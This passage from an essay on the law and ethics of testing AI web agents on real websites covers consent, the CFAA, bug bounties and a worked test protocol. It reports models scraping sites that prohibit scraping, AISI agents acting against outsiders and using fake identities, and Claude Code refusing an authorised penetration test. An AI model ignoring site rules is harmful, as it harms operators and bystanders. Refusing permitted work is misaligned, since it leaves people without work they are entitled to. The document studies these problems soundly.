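The developer's own software, not the agent, would have to read the field when choosing test sites, because an agent often doesn't know it is being evaluated, and telling it could change how it behaves. Besides permission, a tester needs to know which listings its agents may order, which card numbers to use, who will cancel the orders, and whom to call when something goes wrong. Most of that would fit better in a separate document that the field links to.

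#### A testing policy and a contract

A website can give standing permission by publishing a testing policy, similar to a vulnerability disclosure policy. For example, a furniture marketplace could let any tester order a fictitious desk with test-mode payment cards between 2 and 5 a.m. The policy would set out the permission's scope, meaning the systems, actions, times and volumes it covers.

Volume is hard to control this way, because the operator doesn't know how many testers will turn up. If the policy allows each tester 100 orders a day and twenty testers arrive, the marketplace could get 2,000 a day. The policy would need an overall limit and some way for testers to reserve part of it.

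A signed agreement solves this by naming the tester. It can also set out who pays for damage and require the operator to get consent from any sellers whose listings the agents will use. The tester should still check that the person signing has the authority to do so, since a marketing manager, for example, may agree without having any authority over the warehouse.

### Whether agents follow the rules they find

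Written rules would be enough if agents looked for them and obeyed them. Imperial and colleagues tested whether six models do. They gave each model a tool that fetches web pages and told it to scrape the home page of every site in their set. They worded the instruction eight ways, from a bare request to a warning that the model had a legal duty to comply. They counted a violation if a model fetched any page other than the terms or robots.txt from a site that prohibited scraping.

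The table gives the share of prohibiting sites that each model left alone under four of the eight instructions. For comparison, Imperial and colleagues asked 180 people to decide whether to press a button that would scrape a site.

| | Bare request | Links to the rules | Full text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
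| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

Failure to look up the rules explains only part of this. When GPT-5.2 had links to the rules, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but still scraped most of the sites. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations, in 535 of which the model had given a reason. In about 70% of those 535, it had seen no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping. Such mistakes are to be expected, because many sites state their refusal only in the terms.

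Claude's 99.7% in the last column probably reflects a reaction to the words "ignore the terms" rather than to any site's policy, since it also refused 98.5% of the 269 sites that did not prohibit scraping when given the same instruction. It distinguished between sites much better when its instructions included the full text of the rules and no legal warning, leaving alone 83.6% of the prohibiting sites and 8.2% of the others. People were more cautious but worse at telling the sites apart, refusing 48.9% of the prohibiting sites and 38.9% of the others when given the bare request.

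The task was only to fetch a home page, so the results don't show whether agents would respect a rule against submitting a form. Newer models may also do better. Still, developers shouldn't rely on the agent to find out whether a site allows testing. They can read the rules when they choose sites, and have their browser software enforce them. Pasting the rules into the agent's instructions helps too, but the copy has to be current, because most of the models almost never checked the live version once they had the text.

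### Hacking law and broken terms

In the United States, the two main legal questions for a developer that tests without permission are whether it has broken the federal anti-hacking law and whether it has broken a contract.

The anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The relevant part applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and so obtains information. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it if the access costs the company at least $5,000 in a year.

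#### Who accesses the site

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents would not be welcome. Amazon sued because Comet did not identify itself in a way that let Amazon block the agent. In March 2026, a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop.

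The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The CFAA concerns access by a person, not by a tool such as the Assistant, so the court asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site, because only the user's browser ever contacted Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

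The judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site. Wilson Sonsini's client note *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit.

A developer running an evaluation can hardly follow that advice. It usually runs the browser on its own or rented machines, and it writes the task itself, so there is no shopper between it and the site. In a post for Techdirt, Masnick contrasts Perplexity's position with that of Robert Morris, whom a court convicted under the CFAA after he released a worm that took down parts of the early internet in 1988. The worm, like an agent, wasn't a person, but Morris alone had written and released it. Testing an agent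 is not like releasing a worm, but in both cases only one party could be responsible. The ruling that protected Perplexity therefore probably offers little protection to a developer that tests agents on somebody else's site.

#### What authorisation means

If the developer is the one accessing the site, the legal question is whether it has authorisation. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes two decisions that narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they enter parts they are allowed to use and do so for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping publicly available data is not access without authorisation.

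A test that only reads public pages is unlikely to count as hacking, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Under the reasoning of *Van Buren*, placing an order doesn't become hacking merely because it's done as a test.

A tester is in a weaker position once an operator has told it to stop, particularly if the test uses password-protected accounts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, to send promotional messages, and continued after Facebook demanded that it stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the company needed authorisation from both the members and Facebook. The 2026 ruling left that decision standing. A tester may therefore need the operator's consent even when the site's users have agreed, and the operator's consent doesn't replace theirs.

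#### Breaking the terms

A tester that stays within the CFAA can still break a contract. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that its decision left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In the LinkedIn case, hiQ had won on the hacking question, but a lower court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

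Fake profiles, such as ClawBench's Alex Green, are standard in agent testing. Probably no site would sue over a handful of abandoned carts, since it would have to show a loss. A large training run that used thousands of fake accounts would give a site more reason to sue.

An agreement with the operator removes most of this uncertainty, because the operator can authorise the access and waive its own terms for the duration of the test. But it can't waive other people's claims, such as those of a seller who packed a desk for a buyer who didn't exist.

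### The EU's consent rule for real-world tests

The EU's AI Act requires consent for some tests outside the laboratory. Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before selling them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. They don't include a general agent booking tables or buying desks, so Article 60 doesn't apply to most tests of web agents, but it could apply to an agent that ranks candidates on a recruitment site.

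Before such a test, the company has to submit a plan to a national regulator, get its approval and register the test. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. Qualified people have to oversee it, and they must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. The company remains liable for any damage.

The test also needs the informed consent of the people who take part. Under Article 61, they must first learn the test's purpose, any inconvenience it may cause them, how long it will last, how to have the system's decisions reversed, and whom to contact. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then not harm the people involved.

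The Act defines the subject of a test as a natural person, so a company that runs a website can't be one. A developer testing its ranking agent on a recruitment site would need the candidates' consent under Article 61, but not the site's. Article 60 does require an agreement with any organisation that cooperates in the test by using the AI system. A website that the agent only visits isn't using the system, so Article 60 doesn't require an agreement with its operator.

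That makes some sense, because the Act's rules on high-risk systems exist largely to protect people's health, safety and rights from decisions they can't easily challenge. A job applicant has little power to negotiate with a company testing a screening system, whereas a website operator can write terms, block visitors and sue. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, would extend Article 60 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, but would not give website operators a right to be asked.

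A developer could still use Article 61's list when it writes to a website's operator, because an operator deciding whether to take part needs to know much the same things as a job applicant would.

### The case for not asking

The web grew because people could visit and link to sites without asking. Search engines could hardly have started if they had needed written permission from every site, and robots.txt gave site operators a workable way to object. If every new kind of visitor had to ask first, large companies with legal departments would find it easiest to comply, and large sites would gain more power over who can build what.

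Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, takes this worry seriously in his comments in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). He says that if sites put up more contractual barriers, ordinary people could risk being sued whenever they visit a site without checking that they're allowed to. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back a refusal as clear as Amazon's. He thinks operators need the power to turn away hostile traffic, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need. He doesn't think there is an easy answer.

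A more specific argument is that an agent only does what its user could have done by hand. EFF, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity, arguing that users operate the tool. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) develops this idea into a rule that courts should ask whom the agent is acting for. Under this rule, an agent acting for its user would normally inherit the user's right to be on the site, wherever the agent's servers are. It would lose that protection if the company behind it were using the session for its own ends.

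I think most evaluations fall on the wrong side of Wu's line, because nobody wants the desk and the developer is the one who benefits from the visit.

The objection that requiring permission could hinder independent scrutiny is harder to answer. If a researcher who suspected that a large shop charges agents more than it charges people had to ask before testing, the shop could refuse or correct its prices first. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute in support of Perplexity, argued that liability could discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

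ScrapeBench itself apparently tested agents on real sites whose operators had prohibited the visits. To see whether the agents would fetch pages anyway, it ran six models with eight instructions on each of 1,626 sites, for a total of 78,048 attempts. Asking the operators first would have ruined the measurement, because a site that agreed would no longer have been prohibiting the visit. Each site received 48 attempts of at most five pages each, which the operator of a popular site wouldn't notice.

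But this argument defends research into how websites and agents behave when nobody has prepared them. It doesn't justify an AI company practising checkouts on a small furniture marketplace whose conduct nobody is investigating. The company just needs somewhere to test its agent and can use another site if the operator refuses, whereas an independent researcher who wants to examine Amazon can't substitute a different shop.

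Operators also can't opt out of visits they don't notice. Even Amazon, with a clear policy and engineers to enforce it, had trouble blocking an agent that didn't identify itself. Opt-out testing would be more defensible if testers published their lists of sites in advance, identified their agents, gave a contact address and stopped on request. This could be reasonable for agents that read a modest number of public pages. Opting out comes too late for write actions such as placing an order, because a seller may have packed a desk before learning that the order was a test.

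## How a test on a consenting site runs

After an operator agrees to a test, the two sides still have to decide which systems the agent may touch, who watches it and who cleans up. People in computer security have the most practice at this. Companies have long hired outsiders to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, which is called penetration testing. In 2025 a Stanford-led team tried penetration testing with AI agents on a live university network.

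### Agents on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten security professionals with several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other models, and a module checks each finding before submitting it. The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (blocks of network addresses). Seven subnets were open to the internet, and the other five only to people on the university's private connection. Lin and colleagues did not add or remove any machines for the study.

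Under its existing vulnerability disclosure policy, the university offered testers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. The policy also banned excessively disruptive or destructive actions. Testers could target only the 12 listed subnets, not the university's other systems or those of its suppliers and cloud providers. Even on those subnets, they were not allowed to interrupt a service, lock anyone out of an account, permanently damage or delete data, or try to deceive people.

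Some actions are neither clearly safe nor clearly banned. The human testers' instructions let them restart a machine when necessary, but required them to tell a university contact if it didn't come back online. If an action seemed more likely to do harm than good, they had to stop and ask. A website agreement needs a similar rule, since nobody can list every button in advance. But the rule relies on the tester's judgement, which is a weaker safeguard with an agent than with a professional.

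While the agents worked, a member of the research team watched them and a member of the university's IT staff checked the network's logs for signs of trouble. The researcher could see an agent preparing a harmful action before it had any effect, and the IT employee could see effects that were missing from the agent's own record. The research team's monitors were computer science students with security experience, and the IT department had trained them beforehand. They could stop a run by ending the agent's program, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's network connection, and each method worked even if the others failed. AISI's evaluation in July 2026 had no such observers.

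The testers sent their findings to the research team, which worked with the IT staff to confirm them and fix the weaknesses. The university had finished fixing them all before Lin and colleagues published.

#### What the agents found

The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 findings it submitted were valid. The other version, which used only GPT-5, beat half of the professionals, but only 55% of its findings were valid. It cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $59 for the better version.

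Some of the invalid findings came from misreading a page. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. An automatic grader could misread a shop's checkout page in the same way, but the shop can look up whether the order exists.

Two other agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, refused the task even though the university had agreed to it. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and never refused, so an agent's willingness to do a task is a poor guide to whether it has permission.

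No agent left the scope or did anything unsafe, but the study was too small for that to be very reassuring. AISI's agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. If each of the five agent runs in Lin and colleagues' ranking had carried the same risk, there would still have been a 65% chance of no incident. The models and tasks differed, so this only illustrates how little five runs can rule out.

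Consent also made the test less realistic. The IT staff knew about it and manually approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the study measured how well agents find weaknesses but not whether they would get past an alert defender. Similarly, if a shop exempts test agents from its bot checks, the test can't show whether those checks would have stopped them.

The university's students and staff were bystanders. One weakness, found by a human tester, exposed a directory of 27,000 users. Another let anyone list the department's students and staff with their home addresses. Lin and colleagues' ethics statement covers the security professionals, the university and the agents, but doesn't mention telling the students and staff about the test. The university was entitled to have its own network checked, and fixing the leaks benefited the people whose data was exposed. Testing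 whether an agent can buy a saucepan doesn't benefit the shop's customers in this way, so there is a stronger case for keeping the test away from their data.

### Bug bounties that admit agents

In a bug bounty programme, a company publishes a list of systems that anyone may test and pays people who report a real flaw.

HackerOne, which hosts such programmes for other companies, has admitted AI agents since February 2025. Prins's *Welcome, Hackbots* set out the first rules. The agent must follow each programme's policy, a person must confirm each flaw before reporting it, and the operator is responsible for what the agent does. The original text also said agents must not be fully autonomous "yet", and HackerOne's current *Code of Conduct* keeps that rule without the word "yet".

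HackerOne requires the human check before the report, which may come long after the agent has acted on the site. The check therefore protects the company more from false reports than from damage, which other rules have to prevent. Without the company's explicit authorisation, testers may not alter its live data, flood its site with requests, open support tickets or send large numbers of forms. Evaluating a web agent could involve several of these.

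#### Permission for security research only

Many companies on HackerOne use its standard safe-harbour texts, which HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains. The older text covers good-faith security research, defined as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, so it doesn't cover an agent learning to shop online. The newer text, which HackerOne (2026) announced in January, covers research on a company's own AI systems, such as trying to make its chatbot misbehave. It doesn't cover people who use their own AI to test the company's website.

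The US Justice Department's policy has a similar limit. CyberScoop reports that the department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Developers of shopping agents would need a new kind of safe harbour, but they could borrow HackerOne's principle that a company can't retroactively remove protection from research.

Even for security testing, few programmes explicitly invite agents. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) sorted the policies of 590 programmes by searching for words such as "automated" and "scanner". It classed 131 as banning automation, 198 as discouraging or limiting it, 259 as not mentioning it and two as explicitly allowing it. pwnkit makes an AI testing tool and has not released the underlying data, and a keyword search can easily misclassify a policy. The audit also treats silence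 as a lack of consent, although HackerOne's code permits and encourages responsible use of AI tools within each programme's limits. The count is still a useful warning that many policies don't address agents. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* (2025), Prins advised companies to reconsider bans on "automated testing", because these also keep out agents that might find something useful.

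#### GitHub's rules

GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* contains some of the most useful wording for a website agreement. Testers may test only sites that GitHub itself operates, because other companies run some of the sites under its name. GitHub states that its safe harbour can't bind third parties. Testers must use their own accounts and must not affect other users. GitHub recommends that they add a recognisable email address to those accounts so that its staff can tell a researcher from an attacker.

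GitHub allows a single scan of one machine, for example, but considers 65,000 requests in two minutes, or about 540 a second, excessive. Testers who think they have affected the service must stop immediately, without trying to prove how bad the problem is. They must also delete any personal data they have copied, and GitHub may ask them to sign a certificate confirming the deletion.

GitHub also prohibits deceiving its users, which rules out the fake identities that AISI's agent used there.

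#### When testers misuse the invitation

An open invitation can attract people whose aims differ from the company's. Bugcrowd, another bug bounty platform, reported that its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks. Some of the accounts appeared to belong to security firms that were training AI on live targets. The firms submitted many thin reports from several accounts and used Bugcrowd's decisions to accept or reject them as the training signal. Bugcrowd's staff were in effect grading another company's model for free, which violated Bugcrowd's terms.

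Since May 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have required companies that test through HackerOne to identify themselves, verify a responsible person's identity every year and answer for everything done through their account. The companies can't train models on data from the platform without permission, or put confidential information into another company's AI tools. The last rule would be hard for a web agent to follow, because it sends every page it visits to a model, often on another company's servers.

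### Agents on the owner's own pages

A site's owner can also run the test itself. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), whose team included Amazon employees, did this on Amazon's live shopping site in *AGENT A/B*. They used agents in place of customers in an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different groups and compares what they do.

Lu and colleagues compared Amazon's usual list of search filters with a version that hid filters with little relevance to the customer's search. They had a model invent 100,000 shoppers with different ages, incomes and habits, then drew 1,000 at random for agents to play and assigned 500 to each version. Each agent got a task, such as finding a smart speaker for under $40, and could search, open a product, apply a filter, buy or stop. A session ended after at most 20 actions. The 1,000 sessions cost about $2,925. Meanwhile, Amazon ran the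 same comparison on two million human customers.

The agents bought 414 items with the shorter list and 403 with the usual one, though Lu and colleagues give the second figure as 404 elsewhere. They call the difference statistically significant, but a standard chi-squared test on 414 and 403 purchases out of 500 gives about 0.8, not the 5.51 they report. A difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. They also say the human test pointed in the same direction, but they publish human figures only for the usual list, so readers can't compare the size of the effect on people and agents.

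With the usual list, agents also took fewer actions per session than people, about six compared with about 16. The software simplified each page for the agents by removing advertisements and banners. This suits a study of filters, but it would make a poor test of whether an agent can cope with a real shop.

The advantage of this arrangement is that the owner can change the page, compare agents with real customers and look up each order. But the test may also affect people other than the owner. Lu and colleagues define one of the agents' actions as completing a purchase but also count reaching a purchase page as finishing the task, so it's unclear whether the agents placed real orders. If they did, Amazon's agreement would not have covered the independent sellers who had to fill them.

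### Browser trials that sites sign up for

Browser makers can get consent from many sites without negotiating with each one. In an origin trial, a developer registers a site's web address to try an experimental browser feature. The developer gets a token, a piece of text to add to the site's pages, and the browser checks the token before turning the feature on. According to Google, the feature works only on the registered site by default. Google also asks participants for feedback and limits how long each trial lasts.

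Google also limits how much a trial feature is used. Google's *Third-party origin trials* gives the standard limit as 0.5% of all Chrome page loads, and a draft Google design document describes a safeguard that turns a trial off for everyone once use passes a threshold. The limit keeps the web from depending on a feature that might disappear. A panel of test sites could similarly cap total traffic from all developers.

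Companies that supply code for other people's sites, such as a booking form, can also register for a trial on those sites. Google's *What are third-party origin trials?* makes them responsible for notifying the sites. This is convenient, but a site's owner may not learn of the trial if the supplier sends the notice by email and nobody reads it.

One recent trial is for WebMCP, a feature that lets sites offer their functions to agents. For example, an agent can call a "checkout" tool instead of working out which button to press. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* (2026) reports that the trial let sites test the feature on their real traffic for the first time. Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists a similar trial for the Edge browser, with an end date of 17 November 2026. Sites join by adding their domain and agreeing to answer surveys.

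A shop that joins has agreed to try a new way of serving agents, but not to let AI developers place test orders. The token contains nothing about who may visit or what they may buy. Still, the sites that sign up already have some interest in agents and someone who can change the code, so they would be a sensible place to look for volunteers.

### A worked protocol for an online shop

The protocol below combines parts of the cases above, and nobody is known to have run a test in exactly this way.

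Suppose a shop sells kitchenware from its own warehouse, has 40 employees and ships about 600 orders a day. An AI developer wants to know whether its agent can buy the right item, follow delivery instructions and cancel an order. The developer plans 40 tasks with five attempts at each, or 200 runs.

#### Invitation and agreement

The developer writes to the shop's owner to explain the purpose of the test, the number of runs, the dates, what could go wrong and whom to call. The message may look like a scam or reach the wrong person, so the developer follows up by phone and asks who is responsible for the website, the warehouse and the payments. If the developer's AI assistant already sends customers to the shop, the owner may be afraid to refuse. The invitation should promise that refusing won't affect these referrals, though the owner can't easily check.

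The scope allows searching, creating an account, ordering from a list of 60 products, and cancelling. It excludes reviews, customer service chat, gift cards and changes to other accounts. The shop includes only products with plenty of stock, so that a test order doesn't take the last item from a customer. A scope like this will miss some actions, such as emailing a product to a friend, so any action it doesn't explicitly allow is forbidden until the shop approves it.

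The signed agreement also settles matters that can't wait for an accident:

- The developer may use the results to evaluate its agent but not to train a model.
- It names every company that will receive copies of the shop's pages, including the company that runs the model.
- It pays for losses that the test causes, up to an agreed sum, and carries insurance for them.
- The shop waives its own terms of service for activity within the scope, and can't withdraw that protection afterwards.
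- The developer can publish the results without the shop's approval, but has to keep security flaws private until the shop has had time to fix them.

The developer needs separate agreements with any other business whose live systems the agent will use.

#### Accounts, orders and traffic

The shop creates 20 test accounts and marks them in its database. When an order comes from a marked account, the warehouse software doesn't print a packing slip and the payment software uses test mode. The mark shouldn't appear on any page the agent sees, because it could reveal the test.

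The mark that identifies an order as a test can get lost between systems. For example, the shop's order database might pass the mark to the warehouse but leave it out of the courier's nightly file, and a van would then arrive for parcels that don't exist. To check for this, an employee places one marked order by hand before any agent starts and follows it through every system until the next day.

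The 200 runs are split evenly over four weekday mornings, between 5 and 7. No more than two agents work at once, and each can load 20 pages a minute. If a run takes 30 pages, a morning's 50 runs come to 1,500 pages, which two agents could load in about 38 minutes. The rest of the two hours is for checks and delays. The developer's software enforces the limit, and the shop's server has its own limit in case that software fails. Both limits should count requests as well as pages, because one page can trigger dozens of requests.

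Many of those requests go to other companies. In ClawBench, the browser sent an average of about 83 advertising and tracking requests per run of the kind that can change something on a server. At that rate, 200 runs would send about 16,600, which could distort the shop's sales statistics and make it pay for advertising to customers who don't exist. The developer blocks these requests in the browser after confirming that the checkout works without them.

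#### Identifying the agent

The agent's browser sends a label with the developer's name, which the shop can look for in its logs. The label alone isn't enough. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily bots fake such labels. The researchers could tell all six web agents they tested from humans by examining the connection and browser more closely, but a small shop is unlikely to have the tools for that. It can instead accept test traffic only from a fixed set of network addresses and only from the marked accounts.

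An agent that identifies itself might skew the test, because the shop's software might treat it better than an unknown agent. The developer and the shop should agree on which bot checks to switch off, and the developer should report which ones with the results.

#### Links to sites that never agreed

A page for a frying pan may link to the manufacturer's website. An agent checking whether the pan works on an induction hob could follow the link, find no answer and ask through the manufacturer's contact form. The manufacturer never agreed to the test, but one of its employees would spend time answering an invented customer.

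The developer blocks other sites at the network level, where the agent can't change the settings, rather than relying on an instruction to stay on the shop's site. It also removes any separate search or email tool, since an agent can use one to leave the shop without clicking a link.

The block must allow some addresses besides the shop's own, because the page may break without product photos from an image service or a payment form from a payment company. The developer lists the outside addresses that the page needs and allows only the necessary kinds of request to each. For example, the page can load pictures from the image service, but the agent can't open the service's home page or submit a form there. The list can still be too broad, particularly if an address belongs to a hosting company that serves thousands of other sites. If an agent tries to leave the shop's site, the software ends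 the run and records the attempt, and the developer reports these attempts separately from ordinary failures.

If something gets through anyway, the developer tells the manufacturer the same day what was sent and that no reply is needed.

#### Telling staff and customers

The shop tells its warehouse, customer service and fraud staff when the test will run, how to recognise a marked order and how to stop the test. A temporary worker may miss the message, so each test account has a phone number that reaches someone at the developer who can explain a strange order.

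A short notice on the shop's help page gives customers the test dates and a contact address. It's useful mainly to someone who sees something odd. Few customers will read it, and a notice isn't consent, so the rest of the protocol has to work for customers who know nothing about the test. The agents' browser hides customers' names and reviews before it saves a screenshot. If a task depends on reviews, the shop supplies invented ones.

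#### Watching and stopping

As in the ARTEMIS study, one observer from the developer follows the agents and one from the shop follows the server. Two agents can together load 40 pages a minute, too many for a person to read, so the software pauses before each order or cancellation until the developer's observer approves it. If approval is slow, the checkout can time out, and the developer shouldn't count that as the agent's mistake. The observer may also check less carefully after approving many correct orders.

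Either observer can stop the test. The developer can end the agent's program or cut its connection, and the shop can disable the accounts and block the network addresses without asking the developer. The test stops automatically if an unmarked order appears, an agent contacts a site that isn't on the list, or the shop's pages load noticeably more slowly than usual. Stopping during a checkout can leave a product reserved, so the developer keeps a list of open baskets for the shop to clear.

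#### Putting things back

The shop has to reverse each test order separately, because restoring the previous night's backup would also delete the orders that real customers placed that morning. Each morning, after the last run, the developer sends the shop a list of the accounts, orders and cancellations it recorded, and the shop compares the list with its database. An order that appears in only one of them needs an explanation before testing continues.

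Cancelling an order may not remove all its effects. The shop's software might have sent a discount code, added the invented customer to a mailing list or started recommending colanders to people who buy whisks. Accounting rules may prevent the shop from deleting invoices, in which case it needs a way to exclude them from its sales figures. The shop's staff should look for these effects during the trial order, when there is only one order to check.

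#### The report and withdrawal

Within two weeks, the developer gives the shop a report on what the agents did, where they failed and which parts of the site caused them trouble. The developer reports suspected security flaws privately, as soon as a person has checked them. The check is necessary because even the better ARTEMIS version was wrong about two of its 11 findings, and a shop with 40 employees has no team to sort real flaws from false reports.

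The shop can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and a phone call is enough. The developer then stops all runs, helps reverse any open orders and deletes its recordings of the shop's pages by an agreed date. The two sides should decide beforehand whether the developer can keep the scores from completed runs. A shop that can remove them might do so only when they make its website look bad. If the developer keeps them, the published results should at least state that the shop withdrew.

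A site can withdraw consent for part of a test and let the rest continue. When Code.org paused its bug bounty, it stopped payments but still accepted reports by email and offered safe harbour under its *CodeAI Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The kitchenware shop could stop the orders but still let agents browse its products. The developer could honour a full or partial withdrawal within minutes, but only because it had not trained on the recordings. Deleting the files doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

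## How other research has treated people and organisations it did not ask

University researchers sometimes study people and organisations without asking them first, and they have written rules about when this is acceptable. AI developers usually don't have to follow those rules, but the rules are still a useful test of whether a developer has a good reason for not asking. This is partly because several well-known studies have shown where the rules work and where they fail.

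### When a researcher can skip consent

The US rules for research on people grew out of the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979 (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). The commission was responding to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers kept effective treatment from Black men with syphilis so they could continue observing the disease. The report set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part. Beneficence means reducing the possible harms and increasing the possible benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens fairly, and not choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

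Under the first principle, people must receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree without threats or improper rewards. Researchers may withhold some of the information only if the study truly needs it, the hidden part carries no more than minimal risk, and they plan to debrief participants where appropriate. The commission also warned researchers not to confuse studies that disclosure would ruin with those where it "would simply inconvenience the investigator", a distinction central to much of the argument about testing agents on sites without asking them.

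*The Menlo Report* (2012), by a working group that the US Department of Homeland Security funded, adapts these principles to research on computers and networks. A researcher in this field can affect millions of people through a system without meeting any of them. The working group added a fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for what happens. It also explains when a review board can waive consent altogether under US rules. All four of these conditions have to hold:

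1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects, which means roughly the risks of everyday life.
2. The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
4. Where appropriate, the subjects receive more information afterwards.

The current rules, which Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College reproduces for its own researchers, add that researchers who use identifiable private information must show that they could not practicably use it without the identifying details.

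Researchers apply to a review board, which decides whether they meet the conditions and may also require them to tell people afterwards and delete their data on request. Public benefit isn't one of the four conditions, but under the Menlo principles a study should go ahead only if its benefit to society, not counting any benefit to the researchers, justifies the risks to subjects. A waiver doesn't change the law, so a researcher with a board's approval may still need the owner's permission to enter a system.

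Most commercial testing falls outside this system. A company can show millions of customers different versions of a web page without the review a university psychologist would need to do the same. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that no meaningful difference between the two kinds of research justifies this, and that researchers in joint projects could escape review by leaving the experiment to a company. Reviewed studies aren't always careful either. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention telling participants afterwards what the study was about.

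### Privacy questions from invented people

Two privacy laws, the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA, let people ask what data a company holds about them. In 2021, a team from Princeton and Radboud universities emailed websites to find out how they handled such requests. The team took the sites from a ranking of popular websites and from lists of tracking companies, then used software to find the right email address for each (Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, 2021, *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation*).

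What the software sent depended on its level of confidence in an address. At low confidence, it sent nothing. At fairly high confidence, it sent an email describing the study. Princeton University (2021) sent one of these on 14 December, introducing the senders as researchers and asking whether the site followed the two laws. At very high confidence, the software sent one or several emails from invented members of the public, to see how sites treated real users in different places. The team does not say how many sites it emailed.

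The trouble came from the study's use of invented people. The owner of a hobby website, ranked no higher than about 350,000th, received an email citing a section of Californian law, with a reply expected within 45 days. In *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*, the owner describes dreading having to defend a personal project in court. A privacy lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) objected that many businesses would pay outside lawyers to draft an answer without knowing they were part of a study.

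Princeton's review board decided that the study did not involve human subjects because it was about websites' policies. The blog post *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* points out that people run the websites and answer the emails. The team wrote on its page that a site could ignore the emails without adverse consequences, but somebody who received one from an invented person had no reason to look for that page.

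The team stopped sending emails on 15 December. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised three days later, and the team then told recipients to disregard the earlier message. Teixeira and colleagues had deleted every response by the end of the year, so the study produced no findings, although it had caused operators worry and legal bills. It may even have hurt the people it was meant to help. In *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thought the study had potentially made it harder for people to use their privacy rights, presumably because companies would be more suspicious of genuine requests.

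Most of the harm came from what recipients thought was happening. Agent tests can cause harm in the same way. For example, failed payments with invented cards could make a shop's owner think thieves have found the site.

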